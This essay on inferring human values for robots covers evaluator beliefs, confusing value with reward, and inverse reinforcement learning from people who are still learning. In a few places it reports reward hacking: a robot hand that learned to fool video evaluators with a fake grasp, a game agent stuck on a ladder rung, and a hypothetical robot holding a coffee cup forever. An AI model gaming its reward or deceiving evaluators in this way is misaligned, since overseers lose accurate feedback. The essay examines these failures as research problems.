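People correct what they think the robot is doing, and they can be wrong about that too. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. The evaluators, watching on video, sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball because it looked like a grasp, so the robot learned to put its hand there.

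Lang and Forré propose crediting the feedback to the behaviour that the person believes they saw. If the robot knows that the evaluators thought the hand had grasped the ball, their approval shows that they like grasping. In the model, a person's score for what they saw is

score = sum of (believed amount of each feature × its weight)

Suppose the person gives a run a score of −3 because they believe the cup passed close to the laptop and moved too fast, with a value of 1 for each feature. The robot learns only that the two weights add up to −3. If the person then gives −2 to a run they believe was close but slow (values of 1 and 0), the weights must be −2 for closeness and −1 for speed, whether or not the cup was really close in either run.

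The ambiguity generally disappears if the person's beliefs about different runs vary enough to cover every possible combination of features. If the person always believes that a close run is also a fast one, the robot can't separate the two weights.

The difficulty then becomes knowing what the person believes. Lang and Forré show that a broader model of those beliefs can replace the exact one if it can represent everything the exact one can and is still specific enough to remove the ambiguity. They suggest building such models from large pretrained AI systems but haven't yet tested this.

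The theory also assumes that people give scores. To apply it to a push, the robot would have to estimate both where the person thought the arm was going and where they thought they were sending it. If a person at the far end of the table misjudges the distance and pushes away a cup that was never near the laptop, the robot should still learn that they want to protect the laptop.

### When a means looks like an end

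People often act for the sake of later results. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which this person enjoys boring tasks predicts their behaviour correctly 99% of the time. A better model with even small errors may predict less accurately, so predictive accuracy can favour the wrong values.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows how much damage this mistake can do. Its example uses three abstract states, which can be illustrated with the coffee robot. The robot waits by the coffee machine, which has a 10% chance of finishing at each step. When the coffee is ready, the robot holds the full cup beside the person's desk, which slightly annoys the person. It can keep holding the cup there or deliver it, and after a delivery it goes back to waiting.

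| State | True reward | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting by the machine | 0 | 0 |
| Holding the cup beside the desk | −1 | 15.8 |
| Delivering the coffee | 20 | 18.4 |

A state's value here is the total reward expected from that state onward, above the long-run average and measured relative to waiting. Holding the cup has a high value because the coffee is about to arrive.

The best policy is to deliver each cup immediately. A full cycle then takes 12 steps on average, with ten spent waiting, one holding and one delivering. The average reward is (20 − 1)/12, or about 1.6 per step.

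Now suppose the robot learns the reward by asking the person to compare pairs of next steps from the same state. One choice is between continuing to wait and holding the cup beside the desk, and another is between continuing to hold the cup and delivering it. The person thinks ahead, so their choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with the value of each next state in place of its reward. The learning algorithm wrongly treats these choices as comparisons of rewards. With unlimited comparisons linking all three states, the learned reward equals the value, apart from a constant.

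A robot that maximises this learned reward will hold the cup beside the desk forever and never deliver any coffee. Holding the cup earns it 15.8 per step, whereas delivering each cup would earn (15.8 + 18.4)/12, or about 2.9 per step. Its true reward is −1 per step, which is the worst possible result because no state has a lower true reward.

This result is Theorem 3 of Marklund and colleagues. If the machine has a 10% chance of finishing at each step, the theorem applies whenever a delivery is worth more than about 1.12. They also prove that even slightly confusing reward with value leads to the same outcome if the goal is valuable enough and hard enough to revisit. Suppose the machine has only a 1% chance of finishing at each step, and the learned reward is correct except that it gives +1 for holding the cup. Delivering each cup would earn about 0.2 per step, while holding it earns 1, so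 the robot still holds it forever.

Potential-based shaping can also reward the robot for getting closer to its goal, but it doesn't cause this problem. It rewards the robot once for reaching the desk and not for staying there, whereas the harmful reward is given again at every step.

Something similar happened in practice with an AI agent playing the video game Montezuma's Revenge. The agent, which had a learned reward, had to climb a ladder on its way to a key, but Marklund and colleagues report that it stayed on the top rung indefinitely. They expect the same problem wherever a valuable goal is hard to revisit and an unrewarding step towards it is easy to repeat.

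### Does the result apply to corrections?

Marklund and colleagues prove their theorem for comparisons between single steps, and they don't study corrections. Their model of choice does suggest when corrections would have the same problem. In this model, a person judges part of a run by adding up its rewards and then adding the value of the state where it ends:

desirability = rewards along the way + value of the final state

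If the planned and corrected paths end in the same state, the value of that state cancels out of the comparison, leaving only the rewards along the way. This happens when the update rule of Bajcsy and colleagues compares two complete paths to the same goal, so the theorem doesn't apply to the rule in that case. If the planner also has to reach the goal in a fixed time, the robot can't hover beside the desk forever.

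The risk is greater when the robot compares short segments that end in different places. Suppose someone takes over and moves the coffee cup from the far side of the table to beside their desk. They prefer this segment to the robot's own, partly because it brings the coffee closer. A robot that assumes the preference is only about the segment may learn that being beside the desk is good. Marklund and colleagues note that with longer partial runs, the standard method learns a mixture of reward and value, which can still be harmful.

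Wang and Fitzgerald's timestep comparisons come closest to the theorem. They call the result a value function, which seems right, because a robot that treated it as a reward to collect at every step might look for a promising position and stay there.

One remedy is to include the person's expectations in the model of choice, so that the robot can estimate reward and value separately. Marklund and colleagues warn that separating them perfectly may be too difficult, and in their example even a small error causes the worst outcome. Designing tasks in which the robot can't collect the same reward over and over would therefore also help.

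### Why the person values something

The philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx thinks that the confusion between reward and value is more fundamental than a flaw in a particular learning algorithm. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) gives the example of Miriam, who gets vaccinated because she doesn't want the flu. An IRL system may infer that she finds being vaccinated rewarding. That inference would be wrong, and the system would also fail to learn that she wants to avoid the flu.

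de Font-Reaulx suggests representing what a person values together with their reasons. The value of an outcome is its reward in itself plus the difference that the person expects it to make to other things they care about. For example, suppose a ruined laptop is worth −100 to the coffee drinker. They think it has a 5% chance of being ruined if the cup passes close by and a 1% chance if the cup stays away. Keeping the cup away is then worth 4 to them, even if they don't care about distance in itself. With a sealed cup, the chances might be 0.1% and 0%, and keeping it away would be worth only 0.1.

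A robot that has learned to value distance from the laptop for its own sake will carry the sealed cup on the same long detour, while one that has learned that spills could damage the laptop can take the direct path. This second robot can also infer that the person wouldn't want a leaking vase near the laptop, even if they have never corrected it for that.

The criticism applies to some IRL methods more than others. The standard theory distinguishes reward from value and models people as choosing actions for their long-term consequences. If the model includes the flu and how vaccination affects it, IRL can explain Miriam's choice by a reward for staying healthy. The problem arises when the model leaves out the later consequences, or when the algorithm treats her choice as a direct measure of reward. Many robots that learn from corrections have a feature for distance from a laptop but no model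 of what spilled coffee does to it, so they can learn only that distance matters.

Reasons can also rest on false beliefs. If the person wrongly thinks the sealed cup leaks, they will keep pushing it away from the laptop. De Font-Reaulx leaves open whether an AI system should follow what people want or what they would want if they were better informed. In this case, the robot could keep the cup away from the laptop and tell the person that the cup is sealed.

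## Inferring values from someone who is still learning

Someone who wrongly thinks that a sealed cup leaks will probably notice after a few deliveries that it doesn't, and stop pushing it away from the laptop. They wanted to keep the laptop dry all along, but they have learned more about how to do it. People also find out what they like by trying things. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of someone organising a desk who tries different layouts to see what works.

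Most IRL methods assume that a person's choices follow fixed preferences, apart from some noise. If someone tries a layout once and dislikes it, these methods still count the trial as a sign that they liked it. A newcomer's early choices reflect exploration and error as well as preference, and the mix changes as the person learns.

Chan and colleagues measured how misleading this can be. They simulated people using five learning strategies to play a four-option multi-armed bandit, a standard model of trial and error in which a player repeatedly chooses among options without knowing how well each one pays. After five choices, the researchers estimated the payouts in two ways, once with the correct model of how the person was learning and once assuming that the person already knew the best option and sometimes chose another by mistake. For three of the five strategies, the estimate that ignored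 learning gave the true payouts a lower probability than the researchers had assigned them before seeing any choices.

### A learner and a predictor

In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) turn this into a mathematical problem. A learner takes actions and sees the reward for each one. A predictor sees the learner's states and actions but not the rewards, and must estimate the reward function at every step. One of their examples is a service that recommends films to someone who tries many genres before deciding they like thrillers best.

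In the simplest version, the learner faces the same choice every time. In the fuller version, actions change the state, and the predictor estimates the long-run value of each action in each state. In both versions the predictor only watches and receives no corrections, so the results apply only indirectly to a robot that someone is correcting.

The predictor has to assume something about how the learner learns, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues consider two possibilities. One is a no-regret learner. Regret is the total reward that the learner has missed by not always taking the best action. A no-regret learner's total regret can keep growing, as long as the average per step shrinks towards zero. The learner can use any method that achieves this. For example, a learner with a regret of 10 after 100 steps and 100 after 10,000 steps has cut its average from 0.1 to 0.01.

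The other is a Boltzmann learner, which keeps an estimate of every action's reward and chooses Boltzmann-rationally based on those estimates. The estimates approach the true rewards quickly enough that their total error grows more slowly than the number of steps. Because β stays fixed, this learner sometimes takes worse actions even once its estimates are perfect.

It also matters what counts as a good prediction. Suppose the person's true rewards are 1 for a narrow detour around the laptop, 0.8 for a wide detour and 0 for the straight path over it. A predictor that estimates 1, 0 and 0.8 has found the best action. But if something blocks the narrow detour, a robot using this estimate will carry the coffee straight over the laptop. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore use three measures, from the most lenient to the strictest:

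- Best action: how much true reward would be lost by taking the action with the highest estimated reward.
- Boltzmann policy: how far the choice probabilities implied by the estimate are from those implied by the true reward, measured by KL divergence.
- Whole reward: how large the error is for the action whose reward the predictor gets most wrong.

The predictor succeeds on a measure if its total error grows more slowly than the number of steps, so its average error goes to zero. The results are the same for a repeated choice and a changing state.

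| | Best action | Boltzmann policy | Whole reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-regret learner | Proved possible | Proved impossible | Proved impossible |
| Boltzmann learner | Conjectured possible | Conjectured possible | Proved possible |

### What a no-regret learner reveals

One example is enough to prove impossibility. Suppose a learner can take a detour or a straight path, and always takes the detour. Their rewards for the two actions might be (0.5, 0.5), meaning they don't care, or (1, 0), meaning they strongly prefer the detour. The learner behaves identically and has zero regret in both cases, so the predictor can't tell which is true.

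The predictor's best guess is halfway between the two reward functions, at (0.75, 0.25). The distance between them is √(0.5² + 0.5²), or about 0.71, so this guess is off by about 0.35 whichever is true. Any other guess is further from at least one of them. Watching for longer doesn't help, so in at least one of the two cases the predictor's total error is at least 35 after 100 steps and 350 after 1,000.

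The same example rules out success on the other strict measures. The largest error for a single action is at least 0.25 in one of the cases. With β = 1, the indifferent learner's Boltzmann policy takes the detour 50% of the time and the other learner's takes it 73% of the time. The best compromise, about 62%, still has a KL divergence of about 0.03 from each policy at every step. Both reward functions add up to 1, so they differ by more than a harmless constant shift. The difference matters when a robot is running late, because only the indifferent person would be happy for it to take the shorter path.

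Finding the best action is much easier. The predictor assigns a reward of 1 to the learner's last action and 0 to everything else. Suppose the detour has a true reward of 1 and the straight path 0, and the learner goes straight, takes the detour, goes straight again, and then takes the detour every time. The learner's regret is 2. The predictor loses at most 1 on its first guess, which is arbitrary, and then loses 2 more by repeating the learner's mistakes one step late. With rewards between 0 and 1, this rule never loses more than the learner's regret plus 1.

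When actions change the state, Abdel Sadek and colleagues copy the learner's last action in each state and put the extra loss at no more than 1 per state. This seems to assume that a wrong first guess causes loss at only one step. If acting on the guess knocks the cup off the table, there will be no coffee to deliver for the rest of the run, and the loss could be far larger.

The impossibility result means that "no regret" is too weak an assumption to exclude learners who hide their preferences, not that every no-regret learner hides them. Someone who never tries the straight path reveals little, but even a learner who explores a lot can reveal very little. *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* (Guo, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) describes a learner that tries options at random for a set period and then commits to the one with the best average reward. Over a million rounds, the random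 period might last 10,000. This is a no-regret learner, but its random choices don't depend on the rewards, so a predictor can learn which option won but not by how much.

### Estimating rewards from how often people choose

A Boltzmann learner never stops taking the worse actions entirely, and how often it takes them depends on how bad it thinks they are. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use this in what they call the averaging strategy. The predictor counts how often the learner has taken each action and finds the rewards that would make a Boltzmann-rational person choose in those proportions:

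estimated reward of an action = (1/β) × (ln of its share − average ln share) + a constant

The constant fixes the total of the rewards, because that total can't be inferred from choices. Suppose the learner takes the detour 80% of the time and the straight path 20%. With β = 1, the estimated gap between the two rewards is ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4, or about 1.39.

Early exploration distorts the estimate. Suppose the learner makes 200 choices while it still values the paths equally, and then 100 choices after learning the true rewards. It takes the detour about 100 times in the first period and 80 times in the second, which is 60% overall. The estimated gap is then ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, less than a third of the true one. After another 2,000 choices at 80%, the estimate rises to about 1.23. Dropping the first 200 choices would fix the problem immediately, but the predictor isn't given the point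 at which the learner stopped learning.

The error guarantee for this strategy has two parts. One comes from sampling, since the learner's choices are random and the observed shares differ from the underlying probabilities. The other comes from the learner's own mistakes about the rewards. For a repeated choice, with probability 1 − ε, the largest error at step t is at most

(1/κ) × [(2/β) × √(2 ln(2K(T − 1)/ε) / (t − 1)) + f(t − 1)/(t − 1)]

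Here K is the number of actions, T is the total number of steps, and f(t) bounds the learner's total error after t steps. Both parts shrink as the predictor sees more choices. But the whole expression is divided by κ, the smallest choice share or true choice probability of any action, so one rarely chosen action can make the guarantee very weak. The guarantee holds only once the learner has tried every action, because the logarithm of a zero share is infinite.

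The guarantee becomes useful slowly. Suppose there are two actions, β = 1, κ = 0.2, the learner's total error is at most √t, and the guarantee must hold with 95% confidence over about 10,000 steps. After 100 choices, the error bound is 5.7, which is useless when the true gap is 1.39. After 10,000 choices, the bound is 0.57, but nobody will push a coffee robot that many times. Real errors may be much smaller, since this is a worst case.

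The learner's noise helps up to a point. For two actions whose rewards differ by 1, the sampling error is multiplied by 2/(βκ). This factor is about 7 when β = 1, close to its minimum. It rises to about 42 when β = 0.1, because choices barely depend on reward, and to about 60 when β = 5, because the learner hardly ever takes the worse action.

The proof for the strictest measure also implies something about the easier measures, which otherwise have only conjectures. For example, if every estimated reward is within 0.1 of the truth, acting on the estimates loses at most 0.2 reward per step. But this guarantee has the same dependence on rare actions, and it doesn't cover the period before the learner has tried everything. Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture that some method without either limitation can match the Boltzmann policy with a total error that grows roughly with the square root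 of the number of steps. They show that this would also give a guarantee for the best action.

When actions change the state, the predictor applies the same strategy separately in each state, and the guarantee gives less weight to states that the learner rarely visits. The predictor then recovers the long-run value of each action, so a robot that treated this value as a reward could confuse means with ends.

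Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that their Boltzmann learner isn't very realistic, because it eventually knows every reward perfectly. They also assume that an action always earns the same reward in the same state and leave random rewards for future work.

### What the learner currently believes

A person who is still learning acts on what they believe about the rewards. If an early accident convinces them that the detour is dangerous, their choices reflect that belief, whether or not it is true. Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026), in *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, therefore try to recover the learner's current beliefs instead of the true rewards.

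They study learners who behave roughly like Thompson sampling, a strategy that chooses each option with the probability that it is the best one, given the evidence so far. For this kind of learner, the same choice shares can imply very different beliefs depending on how much experience the learner has. In one version of the method, the gap between the believed rewards of two options is

gap = z₁σ₁ − z₂σ₂

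where σ is the learner's uncertainty about an option and z converts its choice probability into a position on a standard bell curve. A probability of 80% gives z = 0.84, and 20% gives −0.84.

Suppose the learner started with an uncertainty of 1 about each option, and the random variation in each reward also has a standard deviation of 1. After it has tried both options three times, its uncertainty about each is 0.5, so an 80:20 split means it believes the gap is 0.84. After 99 tries of each, its uncertainty is 0.1, and the same split means it believes the gap is only 0.17. The Boltzmann model with a fixed β would give the same gap both times. The uncertainties depend only on the starting uncertainty, the size of the random variation and the number of tries, so a predictor that knows the first two can calculate them without seeing any rewards.

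The method stops working once the learner has settled on a choice, because small errors in probabilities near 100% cause large errors in z. If the predictor outputs 60.9% when the true probability is 60.0%, z is off by 0.02. If it outputs 99.9% when the true probability is 99.0%, z is off by 0.76, over thirty times as much. Petriconi and colleagues therefore analyse only rounds in which the learner is still exploring. Their main experiment estimated the probabilities from batches of 500 to 2,000 choices during which the learner didn't update its beliefs, a procedure that is reasonable only when the learner is software.

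### What stronger assumptions make possible

Unlike an expert, who shows only what to do, a learner also shows what to avoid. Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, give the example of a driver learning a new circuit, who gets into dangerous situations that an expert would never enter. Guo and colleagues point out that Russell had already asked, in his 1998 paper on IRL, whether a reward could be determined "by observation during, rather than after, learning". The answer depends on how much the predictor knows about how the learner improves.

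| What the predictor assumes | What it can recover |
|---|---|
| Average regret goes to zero | The best action |
| Boltzmann choices with a known β and converging estimates | The differences between the rewards of all actions |
| A known bandit algorithm that responds to the rewards | How much worse each option is than the best |
| Each policy is a soft improvement on the last | The reward, up to potential-based shaping |
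| Learning by small steps uphill, with a reward linear in known features | The feature weights |

Guo and colleagues infer how far an option falls short of the best one from when a learner gives up on it. One of their learners tries all the remaining options in turn and drops an option once its average reward trails the best by a margin that shrinks with the number of tries, n. In the standard version, the margin is 2√(2 ln T / n), where T is the total number of rounds. Over 10,000 rounds, the gap is about 0.61 for an option dropped after 200 tries and about 0.27 for one dropped after 1,000. Estimating these gaps requires knowing the rule behind the margin. Without the rule's constants, it is still possible to work out relative gaps, such as that one option is twice as far from the best as another.

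They also prove that no predictor can do much better than an error proportional to 1/√n, even if it is given the learner's algorithm. A skilled learner quickly abandons bad options, so it leaves little evidence about how bad they were. Values are easier to infer from people who spend longer on poor choices.

Jacq, Geist and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from a Learner*, extend the idea to tasks in which actions change the state. They assume that the learner's policy improves in a particular way:

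new policy(action | state) ∝ exp(Q_old(state, action) / τ)

Q_old is the long-run value of taking an action and then returning to the old policy, and τ sets how random the learner's choices are. The predictor can infer how much the learner valued each action from the new policy and what the learner expected to do afterwards from the old one. If the predictor also knows τ, the discount factor and how actions change the state, these two consecutive policies are enough for it to subtract the expected future value and recover the reward for each action, up to shaping. If the reward depends only on the state and actions have predictable effects, the predictor can recover the reward up to a constant.

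In a small grid world, Jacq and colleagues stopped a learner after one improvement, when it scored 0.72. They inferred its reward from its exact policies before and after that improvement, and an agent trained on the inferred reward scored 5.68, the highest possible. Watching someone learn can therefore be enough to overtake them. When they had to estimate the policies from 1,000 steps at each stage, the trained agent still scored higher on average than three of the four kinds of learner they tried, including two that didn't improve in the way the method assumes. The fourth kind used Q-learning, a common algorithm, and averaged 3.99 to the agent's 3.65, a difference well within the variation between runs.

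Ramponi and colleagues object that people don't improve steadily. They assume instead that the learner adjusts its policy in whichever direction would raise its total reward fastest, though too large a step can still lower that reward. Suppose a learner can adjust how widely it swings around the laptop and how fast it moves, and cares about distance from the laptop and time saved. A wider swing adds 2 to distance and subtracts 1 from time saved, while more speed adds 1 to time saved. With a step size of 0.1, the learner widens its swing by 0.5 and increases its speed by 0.1. From the speed change, the weight on time saved is 0.1/0.1 = 1. From the swing change, twice the weight on distance minus the weight on time saved is 0.5/0.1 = 5, so the weight on distance is 3. Even without knowing the step size, the predictor can recover the ratio of 3 to 1.

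In practice the predictor has to estimate the policies and these effects from behaviour. Ramponi and colleagues prove that the error shrinks as the predictor sees more runs from each stage of learning, but seeing more stages can't fully make up for having too few runs from each. Their method recovered the weights of four kinds of learner in a grid world, while the method of Jacq and colleagues failed on one of them and needed more stages for two others. Ramponi and colleagues' method also did better on a simulated hopping robot, but there it had the advantage of a short list of suitable features, while the other method had to learn its reward with a neural network. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) also assumes that the agent learns by gradient steps, with a small learning rate that the predictor knows.

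A predictor may have a rough estimate of how well someone is doing without a model of how they learn. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, assume a limit on how far each of several imperfect demonstrators falls short of the best behaviour, and keep every reward function that satisfies all the limits. Suppose one person takes the detour 80% of the time and the straight path otherwise, and loses at most 0.1 per run on average by not always choosing the better path. The detour could then be better by at most 0.5, since they miss it 20% of the time, or the straight path could be better by at most 0.125, since they miss it 80% of the time. If another person with the same preferences always takes the detour and loses nothing, the detour must be at least as good as the straight path. Together, the two people show that the detour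 is better by between 0 and 0.5.

The careless person supplies the upper limit here, because often making a mistake without losing much shows that the mistake isn't serious. Kim and colleagues don't study a single learner, but a predictor could treat the stages of one person's learning as separate demonstrators if it had accurate limits for each stage. If the careless person actually loses 0.15 per run, the method could rule out the true reward.

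### When the person correcting the robot is also learning

None of these methods learns from corrections. When a person corrects a coffee robot by pushing it, the push shows which path they currently think is better. The argument that Losey and colleagues' update rule moves the weights in a broadly correct direction depends on the corrected path being truly better, but a beginner's corrected path often won't be.

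Suppose the robot's cost weight on closeness to the laptop is 0.2 and its learning rate is 0.1. On Monday the person pushes the cup closer to the laptop to save time, which raises the closeness total by 3 and lowers the weight to −0.1. Coffee splashes on the keyboard, so on Tuesday they push the cup back out by the same amount, and the weight returns to 0.2. The person has learned to keep the cup away from the laptop, but the robot's weight is the same as before Monday because the update rule treats the mistaken push and the informed one as equally good evidence.

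Giving more weight to recent corrections would help, but it leaves less data to average over. The robot could also copy the person's latest correction, much as the predictor copies a no-regret learner's last action. But the predictor's guarantee relies on the learner continuing to learn, and a robot that acts on corrections affects what the person gets to try. If it obeys the first push and takes the detour from then on, the person may never find out that they would have been happy with the straight path. They then stop correcting the robot, so it gets no evidence that anything is wrong.

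Chan and colleagues study this problem with their assistive bandit. In each round, the person suggests an option, the robot decides which option to use, and the person sees the reward. The robot sees only the suggestions. A suggestion is similar to a correction, except that the robot can overrule it.

If the person already knows what they want and only slips occasionally, the robot can use whichever option they have suggested most often, and it will make only a limited number of mistakes however long it runs. The same rule can fail permanently when the person is still learning what they want. Suppose they already know what the straight path is like. The detour is better on average, but their first detour happens to go badly. They suggest the straight path next time, the robot takes it, and neither of them ever tries the detour again.

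The robot can solve this problem by exploring on the person's behalf. Chan and colleagues prove that if the person most often suggests the option with the best average so far, a robot can eventually settle on the truly best option. The robot usually picks the option the person has suggested most often, but keeps trying every option at a gradually decreasing rate.

The best learners aren't always the easiest to help. Someone who suggests the same path after a good delivery and switches after a bad one learns poorly alone, because a single accident makes them abandon a good path. But if every delivery is either good or bad, the robot can infer exactly how the last delivery went from their next suggestion. The robot can then do the learning itself, and in theory the pair can match the best possible bandit player. In simulations with four options and 50 rounds, this pair had a regret of 3.5,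 compared with 3.2 for the best learner playing alone.

Chan and colleagues also tested what happens when the robot's model of how the person learns is wrong. The table gives the change in total reward over 50 rounds compared with no assistance.

| How the simulated person chooses | Robot has the right model | Robot assumes the person already knows the best option |
|---|---|---|
| Best average so far, with occasional random choices | +2.13 | −3.95 |
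| Same again after a success, switch after a failure | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Thompson sampling | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours uncertain options, with some noise | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Close to the best possible strategy | −0.71 | −1.50 |

A robot that ignored learning was worse than no help for four of the five strategies. Assuming the wrong kind of learning could also do harm. However, a robot trained with the simulated people in the top row improved the results of all four weaker strategies, so a rough model of learning may be better than none.

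In a variant where the robot could either act or let the person choose, the trained robot first tried the options evenly so that the person could see what they were like, then watched what the person chose and kept choosing the same thing. Few people would want a robot to explore this way by carrying hot coffee over their laptop. It could try the same paths with an empty cup, but the person would then learn how they feel about the arm passing close by, not about spills.

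The people in these experiments were all simulated and followed simple, consistent strategies, and Chan and colleagues note that researchers don't have access to the strategies real people use. In the assistive bandit, the person's situation also resets each round, whereas in real life one event can affect later choices. For example, a spill on Monday may break the person's laptop, so they have no working laptop to protect on Tuesday.
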